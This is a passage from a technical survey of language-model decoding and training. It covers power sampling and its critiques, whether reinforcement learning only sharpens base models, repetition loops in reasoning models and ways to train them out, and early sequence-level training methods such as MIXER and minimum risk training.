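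Later samplers are faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor by generating eight trial continuations for each of eight candidate tokens. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 texts in parallel at temperature 1/α. Each text has a weight, which is multiplied after every token by Σ p(w)^α, the sum that temperature sampling divides by. On the tree, texts starting with B get 2.4 times (0.82/0.34) the weight of texts starting with A, which is exactly the missing correction. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops others. It scored 71.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for Metropolis-Hastings.

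### Sampling the distribution or finding likely text

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers gets close to the power distribution at practical budgets. They attribute the gains to finding likely text, regardless of which distribution the sampler is meant to follow. Both accounts predict better scores, so accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

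Changing α is one way to distinguish a correct sampler from a search that just keeps the likeliest candidates. The sampler should produce more probable texts as α rises, while the search will hardly respond. Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC on a MATH500 question with α at 1.5, 2 and 4, and its outputs stayed in nearly the same narrow band of log-likelihoods. In a run with 64 parallel texts, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight texts effectively counted, and the final 64 texts shared six distinct beginnings. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler got stuck at high α, accepting almost only rewrites that were more probable. Ji and colleagues' estimate has a similar weakness, because the probabilities of long continuations differ so much that the likeliest trial dominates the average.

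Talwar and colleagues also built a method that searches for likely text without any attempt to follow the power distribution. It writes 16 texts at temperature 0.25, keeps the four most probable every 64 tokens, and copies them to restore the number to 16. This variant of best-of-N recovered 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature on MATH500:

| Model | Temperature 0.25 | Power-SMC | Best-of-N with copying | Fine-tuned towards π_α |
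|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |

On GPQA, the variant scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC. Ordinary best-of-N, which picks the output with the highest average log-likelihood per token, beat Power-SMC on all three models by less than one point, or one or two questions out of 198.

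The last column comes from training a model to produce the power distribution directly. This is possible because the distribution is also the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. If the reward in the KL-penalised objective is the reference model's own log-likelihood, the exact solution becomes

p_ref × exp(log p_ref / β) = p_ref^(1 + 1/β), up to rescaling.

As Tomihari and Sato point out, this is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 corresponds to α = 4. Talwar and colleagues' fine-tuned model starts as a temperature sampler and only has to learn the look-ahead correction. It gave the best results of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0% on GPQA against 36.5% for the next best. On Phi it scored 3 points below Power-SMC on MATH500 and 1.2 points above it on GPQA. On the Qwen2.5-7B base model it collapsed into very short answers.

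The α test and the copying test are good evidence that the samplers work as searches, at least on mathematics. The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence that the power distribution is a useful target. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the target plus an unknown constant, so it shows whether the model is getting closer to the target but not how far away it still is. All runs also used a single random seed.

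The closest thing to a reply first appeared in May 2026, before the critique. In *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) agree that Karan and Du's sampler can converge slowly, and attribute this to where it cuts the text. A few early tokens may determine whether a proof uses induction or contradiction, while a random cut usually lands later and only rewrites details. Their sampler is more likely to cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. They prove that, in an idealised tree of nearly equally likely solutions, the number of steps it needs grows with the number of decisions, not tokens.

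The new cuts raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 67.4% to 71.9%. With a similar number of generated tokens, the method beat ordinary best-of-N in all six comparisons and low-temperature best-of-N in five of six. This is evidence against simple selection among finished texts, but Zhou and colleagues' matched-budget test didn't include the critique's stronger alternative, which copies promising texts during generation. They also found that their outputs were more probable than the original sampler's, but a better search would have the same effect, so the dispute remains open.

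### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

According to the sharpening account of reasoning gains, reinforcement learning mostly moves probability towards solutions that were already likely under the base model. The evidence is mixed. Tomihari and Sato cite work by Yue and colleagues in which trained models solved more problems than their base models on the first try, but often fewer when both had many tries. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that models trained for longer could stay ahead even with many tries. Karan and Du seemed to strengthen the account by coming close to GRPO's scores using only the base model's probabilities.

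If the October critique is right, those results show that a search for likely text often finds correct solutions, but not that GRPO produces anything like the power distribution. GRPO also differs in principle from raising probabilities to a power, because only a reward can change which of two texts is more probable. On the five-text tree, a reward for B2 turned the rarest text into the greedy output, which no value of α could do.

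Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on the 2024 and 2025 problems, scoring 9.6% and 13.8% against 16.7% and 13.3% for greedy decoding. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 points for this model, while GRPO added 13.3. The baseline there used temperature 0.6, which partly explains why power sampling's gain looks much smaller than in Karan and Du's results.

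Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the text, but used the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The later replacements also mattered. Using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's tokens.

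This rules out the idea that the gain comes only from choosing the base model's most probable token more reliably. The gain could still come from sharpening over whole texts, because look-ahead can change which token is most probable. On the tree, the most probable first token is A under the base model but B under its sharpened version with α = 2. The failure of power sampling on AIME doesn't settle the matter either, since the sampler may have been even further from its target on such long texts.

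A more direct test would compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the same texts. If training only raised whole-text probabilities to a power α, the trained model's log-likelihood for any one prompt would be a linear function of the base model's, with slope α. Departures from the line would show where the reward had changed the order. For now, the evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning makes much use of what the base model can already write, but matching scores are not enough to show that it merely amplifies the base model's ranking.

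### Where higher likelihood helps

How can likely text be good in these experiments when the most likely text is so often bad? Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give a formula that accounts for both. If P is the chance that a text drawn from the power distribution is correct, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-likelihood of correct texts minus that of incorrect ones, both taken under the current power distribution. Raising α a little helps if correct texts are more probable on average, and does harm if they are less probable. For very large α, only the most probable text matters, so P approaches 1 if that text is correct and 0 if it isn't. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and collapse later, when correct texts are likelier on average but the mode is wrong.

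On the tree, if the three A texts are wordings of the right answer and both B texts give the same wrong answer, accuracy falls from 60% at α = 1 to 48% at α = 2 and 24% at α = 4. A majority vote over many samples would switch from the right answer to the wrong one between α = 1 and α = 2. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns of the related danger that repeated samples may settle on a stable but incorrect consensus.

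The same arithmetic applies to empty outputs. In the contaminated-data example of Yoshida and colleagues, 0.1% of translations are empty and the rest are spread evenly over about a million good ones. Under the power distribution, the empty text's share would grow to 51% at α = 2 and over 99.999% at α = 4. With only 1,024 good translations, its share would stay at about 0.1% even at α = 4. The safe amount of sharpening therefore depends on how many ways there are to write a good answer.

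Practical samplers mostly avoid this problem because they compare only the texts they draw, and few of those are empty. Talwar and colleagues attribute the collapse of their fine-tuned base model to the higher probability of short texts, and think the other methods avoided collapse because they didn't converge. Their best-of-N results are consistent with this explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the text with the highest total log-likelihood scored 62.6% on MATH500, slightly below a single low-temperature sample. Length normalisation raised the score to 67.2%.

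Favoring complete solutions with higher likelihood has helped most consistently on MATH500 and HumanEval, when the sharpening was moderate. On GPQA, the gains over low-temperature sampling are small and uneven. On the 2026 AIME, Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 5.7% at low temperature to 9.4%, or about one more problem out of 30. Models already trained to reason at length may also do worse if sharpening starts too early. Azizi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved 46.8% of HumanEval tasks with ordinary sampling, 40.8% at temperature 0.25, and 50.6% with Power-SMC, which raised α gradually over the first 100 tokens.

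The best α also varies between questions. Xiao and colleagues tried five values on 20 MATH500 questions and found that one question did best at α = 16, while another already reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. Their adaptive method raises α when the more probable samples also tend to give the same answers as other samples, and lowers it when they don't. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for power sampling with α fixed at 4. Much of the improvement may come from the majority vote the method takes over its samples at the end, since Ji and colleagues got 78.9% from the same model with an ordinary majority vote over 16 samples.

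## Loops and texts that never end

In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, power sampling nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition. Some decoders can run forever on a model even when plain sampling from it ends every text with probability 1. Suppose a model gives "la" a probability of 0.6, "da" 0.3 and the end marker 0.1 at every step. Plain sampling stops after ten tokens on average, but greedy decoding picks "la" every time and never stops. Top-k sampling with k = 2 and top-p sampling with p = 0.8 never stop either, because they keep only "la" and "da". Beam search of width 2 also never stops, because its best partial text always has two continuations that are more probable than ending it. The endless "la la la" from greedy decoding has probability zero under the model, since 0.6ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows.

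### When a decoder is consistent

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call a model consistent if it gives infinitely long texts a total probability of zero. A decoder is consistent with respect to such a model if it also returns a finite text with probability 1. Plain sampling is always consistent in this sense because it reproduces the model's own distribution.

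Most networks are consistent, meaning that they give endless texts a total probability of zero. If the end marker has a probability of at least ξ at every step, the chance that a text has not ended after t steps is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which tends to zero for any ξ > 0. Such a lower bound exists whenever the network's internal values are bounded, because its logits are then bounded too.

In their main theorem, Welleck and colleagues prove that for any decoder that drops at least one of the least probable tokens at every step, there is a consistent model with which it produces an infinite text every time. They construct a small network whose internal values stay between −1 and 1, which makes it consistent. They then choose output weights that give every ordinary token a positive logit and the end marker a negative one. The end marker is therefore always the least probable token, so the decoder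 always drops it.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training produces one. To see what happens in practice, the researchers trained two kinds of recurrent network on Wikipedia sentences and had them continue ten-token beginnings. The table gives the share of continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence. (An LSTM is a recurrent network with a better memory for long sequences.)

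| Decoder | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top-p, p = 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

With GPT-2, 37.9% of greedy continuations reached the 500-token limit. This is weaker evidence of endless text because the limit is lower, but few of the human continuations were nearly that long.

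The simplest fix is to keep the end marker among the candidates at every step of top-k or top-p sampling. This can't help greedy decoding, so Welleck and colleagues also designed a self-terminating model, in which the probability of ending at step t is

1 − s₀ × s₁ × … × sₜ, where the network sets each s between 0 and 1 − ε.

The probability of the end token can only rise, and greedy decoding has to stop once it passes 1/2, which takes at most about 0.69/ε tokens. For GPT-2, ε was set to 0.0025, which guarantees an end within 277 tokens. The share of texts still unfinished at the 500-token limit was therefore certain to drop to 0%, from 37.9%. The more informative result is that perplexity worsened from 20.9 to 27.3.

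Guaranteeing that a text will end doesn't make it good. One self-terminating model still repeated "of the Order" over and over before it stopped. The guarantee also suits short texts better than long ones. ε would have to be below 0.000023 to leave room for 30,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Early work on repetition

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trace the history of the problem in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the generic, repetitive text that beam search and low temperatures produce. An early remedy, unlikelihood training, added a loss term that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. Li and colleagues later linked repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training data, and loops became less severe as data improved and models grew.

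Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOCUS & RePAIR* that unlikelihood training discourages some tokens without indicating which ones should replace them. They tested it on models whose width had been cut by a quarter through pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs. Unlikelihood training lowered the share of highly repetitive texts from 7.3% to 5.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the share rose from 1.1% to 1.5% on Llama-2-13B.

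### Loops in reasoning models

Severe loops returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. For each problem, they generated 20 answers at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token string appeared in it at least 20 times.

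| Model | Looping answers under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The definition is strict in order to exclude harmless repetition, such as a recurring formula. If it counted strings of ten tokens that appear ten times, the rate for OpenThinker3-1.5B would be 84%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless.

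Most of these models were trained by distillation, in which a student model learns from texts written by a larger teacher. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would give the same answers under greedy decoding, so the gap between 30% and 4% points to errors in what the student learned. Even small errors can matter, because greedy decoding depends only on which token is most probable. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception, since they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

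Model size may matter less than the first rows of the table suggest. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The 7B distilled Qwen model looped on 62% of tasks and the 32B version on 50%, but the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3 all looped on 27% to 31%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, much stronger models from 2025, still looped on 5% to 7%.

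### When the right step is hard to recognise

Pipis and colleagues prove a proposition that explains how a student can loop when its teacher doesn't. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and repeats an earlier step with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding with the teacher would move on. The student recognises the repeating step, but can't tell the right step from four others, each of which is right equally often in similar situations. If q₀ is its probability of repeating and q₁ to q₅ are its probabilities for the five candidate steps, its average loss is

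−0.3 log q₀ − (0.7/5) × (log q₁ + … + log q₅).

This is lowest when q₀ = 0.3 and each of the other five probabilities is 0.7/5 = 0.14. The student still moves on 70% of the time under plain sampling, but repeating is now the most probable single step. If repeating leads back to the same choice, greedy decoding repeats forever. In general, with n indistinguishable steps and a repeating step of probability p, repeating is the most probable step when p > (1 − p)/n, so at p = 0.3 three indistinguishable steps are enough.

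To test this, the researchers trained a small Transformer on walks through a graph. A start node leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, only one of which ends at the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When the paths were shorter, which made the right one easier to learn, greedy decoding no longer looped and reached the goal almost every time.

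Evidence from real models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. On an AIME problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop, then sampled 50 continuations from it and 50 from its teacher model, all at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's.

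### When the same mistake comes back

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second experiment, each training walk followed one of the five paths at random and returned to the start if it reached a wrong end. The correct probability of each path at the hub was therefore 0.2. The model learned these probabilities with small errors that persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept taking the same wrong path. On average, it took its most frequent path 11.8 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

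A tendency to repeat the path just taken would not explain the whole pattern, because the model's second choice at the hub also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, and greedy decoding never takes the second choice. A further test lowered the probability of each already-tried path by 0.1 in the training walks. The model then reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never tried a path twice.

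### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next more likely. In the two OpenThinker3 loops that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 as the loop continued. They reproduced this in the graph task by making one training walk in a thousand go around in circles. Such rare examples hardly affect a normal walk, but after the model has circled several times, its output resembles them much more than anything else in the data.

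Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate when a model can no longer escape a repetition loop. The chance of one more repetition is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Under plain sampling, a loop of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a 36% chance of repeating once more and about a 0.0035% chance of repeating ten more times. But top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes every alternative to a token that has a probability of 0.9 or more, so the same loop is certain to continue unless one of its token probabilities falls below 0.9.

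One experiment repeated 150 short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven models. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, the models had no chance of leaving the loop during the last ten repetitions for between 71% and 100% of the passages. Plain sampling always left some chance, though it may be too small to matter. When Qwen3-4B wrote 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists, with the recommended settings, 59 looped until the 3,000-token limit. Without truncation, 53 still did so at the same temperature of 0.6, and 24 did at temperature 1. In this test, the low temperature therefore contributed more to looping than the truncation did.

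Decoders can also penalise repeated tokens. A fixed penalty may be too weak once the loop's probabilities are close to 1, while one that keeps growing eventually breaks the loop. But sound reasoning often repeats expressions too. DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 points in Chen and Wang's tests. They propose counting how many times a continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens, and raising the penalty as that count grows. Accuracy stayed at its usual level when this rule replaced DRY's length rule, and only one of 1,800 structured texts looped until it reached the length limit.

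*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a repetition penalty lowered a fine-tuned reasoning model's accuracy by 9.7 points but its base model's by only 0.4. The paper interprets some of the fine-tuned model's repetitions as part of the model's argument.

### Temperature as a remedy

All the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped less at higher temperatures. The five-step example shows both why this works and what it leaves unsolved:

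| Temperature | Student repeats | Student takes the right step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

At temperature 1 the student escapes loops easily, but it takes the right step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher. If every wrong step leads back to the same choice, the student needs an average of about 7 attempts and the teacher about 1.4.

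The graph experiments show the same difference. In a version of the first task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner almost always would. In the second task, where the errors were small, the model's walks averaged 29.6 tokens and a perfect learner's 29.9. A higher temperature therefore works well against slight errors among equally good options, but it can't make up for what the model hasn't learned.

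The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures, even though most loops had disappeared. This fits the explanation, although a weaker model could need more text for other reasons, such as extra checking. Some loops persist even at temperature 1, where Duan and colleagues found repeating strings of digits in long calculations.

### Training the loops out

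In January 2026, Liquid AI, a company that makes small models for phones and laptops, reported how often one of its reasoning models looped after each stage of training. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the share of looping answers hardly changed when the model learned from worked solutions, but fell sharply in the two stages after that:

| After this stage | Looping answers |
|---|---|
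| Mid-training, with reasoning examples | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

For preference training, the company generated five sampled answers and one greedy answer to each prompt. If any of them looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, regardless of the judge's score. Early in reinforcement learning, the company also penalised repeated strings of tokens. Both stages changed much else about the model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either measure. Reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to prevent looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which adds some reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning, looped about as often as the original.

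Newer methods target the place where a loop begins. In an unpruned Llama model using greedy decoding, Lee and colleagues found that replacing just the first two tokens of a loop with other highly probable tokens cut the share of repetitive texts from 26.6% to 10.8%. Their training method, RePAIR, takes a pruned model's continuation from the point where a loop begins, pairs it with a better one from the original model, and trains the pruned model to give the better one a higher probability. On pruned Llama-3.1-8B, RePAIR reduced the share of repetitive texts from 7.3% to 2.2%, while unlikelihood training reduced it to 5.4%.

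In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* described a method that trains on a single token per example. It works as follows:

1. The model answers hard problems at a low temperature, and a program looks for passages that repeat at least four times.
2. The program marks the first token of the first repetition as rejected. Common ones are "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait".
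3. It takes up to 20 other tokens that the model considers likely at that position as the chosen ones.
4. Training raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one, while a penalty holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its old logits.

The looping rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose for both. Training for too long damaged the models and often created new loops, so the company stopped training when the chosen tokens won in about 35% of examples.

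This method doesn't teach the model which step is right. In the five-step example, removing the repeating step would raise the probability of each of the others from 0.14 to 0.2. Greedy decoding would then stop repeating that step, but it would pick the right one only one time in five. The higher scores suggest that the two models could already solve many of the problems they had looped on.

The training also changed which temperature worked best. Beforehand, the LFM2.5 model scored higher as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterwards, both models did best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse near temperature 1. For these two models, the benefit of a high temperature seems to have come mainly from avoiding loops rather than from exploring more solutions.

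## Training on whole outputs the model writes itself

Liquid AI's model looped far less once the company trained it on its own answers. Researchers had used this approach for about a decade by then, originally to fix a problem with teacher forcing, which trains a model only to continue text that a person wrote. When the model generates text, it continues what it has already written, including any mistakes, and it hasn't been trained to recover from them. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this discrepancy between training and generation exposure bias.

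A model that makes a mistake at 1% of its tokens has only a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without one. Exposure bias requires either an imperfect model or a selective decoder. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, plain sampling would produce each beginning as often as people do, but greedy decoding could still reach unfamiliar beginnings, as it did in the endless "la la la" example.

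### Four methods from 2015 and 2016

One early remedy feeds the model some of its own predictions as input but keeps the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can teach the wrong thing. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth human word, so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

**Mixed training.** Their own method, MIXER, scores whole outputs with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE samples a text y, compares its reward r(y) with a baseline b, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

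(r(y) − b) × ∇ log p(y | x),

where ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction that raises the text's log-likelihood fastest. Texts that beat the baseline become more probable and the rest become less probable. On average, these steps raise the expected reward. REINFORCE alone got nowhere from a random start, because random text almost never earns a reward, so MIXER introduces it gradually:

1. The model first trains on human texts with the usual likelihood loss.
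2. It then keeps the human beginning of each text but samples the last two or three tokens itself, and REINFORCE trains those tokens.
3. Every few passes through the data, the sampled part grows by another two or three tokens, until the model writes the whole text.

The decoder inside the training loop is therefore plain sampling. Ranzato and colleagues tested the results with greedy decoding, using word overlap with human texts as both the reward and the test score (ROUGE-2 for headlines, BLEU for the other two tasks):

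| Task | Likelihood training | Own predictions as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German-English translation | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other methods with beam search. But the ranking depended on the decoder. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, list translation scores for the same models at a beam width of 10. MIXER scored 21.8, lower than the 22.4 of the model trained on its own predictions as input.

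**Minimum risk training.** Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sample 100 translations of each sentence, remove duplicates and add the human translation. Training then raises the average BLEU score of this set, with each candidate weighted by

Q(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, summed over the candidates y′ in the set.

The training loop again decodes by plain sampling, but the weights it gives the candidates are far from the model's probabilities. Shen and colleagues found that α = 0.005 worked best. At that value, a candidate that is e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times less probable than another gets only 18% less weight, so the method weights the sampled candidates almost equally.

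The tests used beam search of width 10. BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-English test sets, by 1.4 points on English-French and by 1.6 on English-German. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese-English translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the new model's translation in about 54% of cases and the old model's in about 23%.

**Self-critical training.** *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) uses the reward of a greedily decoded caption as the baseline b in REINFORCE. For each image, the model samples one caption and decodes another greedily. The sampled caption becomes more probable only if it earns a higher reward than the greedy one, which is the caption a user would have seen.

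Their reward was CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with several human captions of the same image. With greedy decoding, the score of their simplest model rose from 90.9 to 106.3. Beam search added 3.1 points before this training and nothing afterwards. A likely reason is that the training made the distributions much more peaked. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, the average log-probability per word of the best caption rose from −1.23 to −0.19, equivalent to a typical word probability rising from 29% to 82%. Training on METEOR, another overlap score, instead raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5.

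Rennie and colleagues argue that the greedy baseline forces the model to improve under the decoder it will use. The mathematics supports a weaker claim. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled text has no effect on the average update, because

Σ p(y) × b × ∇ log p(y) = b × ∇ Σ p(y) = b × ∇ 1 = 0.

Self-critical training therefore raises the same expected reward as ordinary REINFORCE. Using the greedy output's reward as a baseline reduces the noise in the updates, but it doesn't make that reward the objective. In a comparison over four runs, the greedy baseline scored 113.8 and a learned baseline 113.2, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the greedy decoder. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) later got better results with another baseline, without extra computation.

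**Beam search optimisation.** Wiseman and Rush went further and built the loss out of the decoder's mistakes. Their model gives each partial text a raw score instead of a probability. Probabilities after a wrong beginning still have to add up to 1, whereas raw scores can all be low. Training works as follows:

1. A beam search of width k runs on the training sentence, while the program also keeps track of the human text.
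2. Whenever the human text's score fails to exceed that of the k-th candidate by at least 1, the loss grows by an amount that depends on the shortfall.
3. The search then restarts from the human text up to that point.
4. At the end, the human text has to beat the best wrong candidate by the same margin.

The method needed a model already trained on likelihood, and it processed about a ninth as many tokens per second at beam width 6. On German-English translation with a test beam of 5, it raised BLEU from 24.0 to 26.4. The most informative test varied the training and decoding beam widths separately on a task of putting shuffled words back in order. The table gives the BLEU scores.

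| Beam width in training | Greedy decoding | Test beam of 5 | Test beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training) | 26.1 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| 6 | 28.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| 11 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 34.9 |

Greedy decoding did best after training with the narrowest beam and got worse as the training beam widened, while results with both wider test beams improved. This is because, with a training beam of 11, the loss only requires the correct beginning to stay ahead of the eleventh candidate until the last step. That is enough for a test beam of 10 to keep the correct text, but greedy decoding loses it as soon as another word ranks first. In a grammar-parsing task, compared with likelihood training, training with a beam of 6 lowered the share of words attached correctly from 87.3% to 86.9% under greedy decoding but raised it from 88.5% to 91.0% with a test beam of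 5.

### How little the order changed in translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether such gains come from the reward. They trained a Transformer on German-English data, then continued training it with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. The test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

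A constant reward contains no information about quality. Its average effect on the logits is zero, but its typical effect is not. Suppose a token has probability 0.9. In nine draws out of ten, the sampler picks it and the update raises its logit by 0.1 units. In the tenth, the sampler picks another token and the update lowers the logit by 0.9 units. These changes cancel over many visits to the same beginning, but training visits most beginnings only a few times, so in most cases the logit only rises. Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect. In their translation model, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82, much as it would if the temperature were lowered.

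They also checked where the model ranked the next word of the human translation before and after training with the BLEU reward. After training, more of these words ranked first and fewer ranked second, but the number at each rank from third to tenth hardly changed. When the human word had not ranked first before training, it had ranked fourth or lower about half the time, which was usually too low for training to raise it to first. In simulations that started from a real model's logits, 100,000 updates made the best token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. These rankings are of single next tokens, so they don't directly show how the ranking of whole translations changed.

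Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training doesn't maximise the expected reward, because it compares candidates only within the sampled set. In their example with three outputs, the optimum gives the best output a probability of 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.560.

The constant-reward experiment is strong evidence against crediting small gains to the reward, but it covers only one system, which drew one sample per update and accepted one translation per sentence. Shen and colleagues' gains on Chinese-English were more than ten times as large, and their human judges noticed them, but they started from an early model. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that stronger systems were hard to improve with reinforcement learning, and that in one large system the gains in BLEU didn't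 show up in human evaluation.

Moving a few tokens from second place to first can still matter a lot. In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, about 4% of tokens accounted for most of the gain. Reasoning models also train under better conditions than the translation systems did, because they sample several answers per question and a checker accepts any correct one.

### What an average leaves open

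Shen and colleagues illustrate minimum risk training with three candidate translations that have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 ranks them correctly and has an expected reward of 0.71. But a model with probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 has a slightly higher expected reward, 0.715, although its most probable translation is only the second best. Giving the worst candidate less probability raises the expected reward more than misordering the other two lowers it.

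The gap can be much larger. In the earlier example, a wrong answer has probability 0.4 and three right ones have 0.2 each. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6. If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding picks the wrong one and gets a reward of 0.

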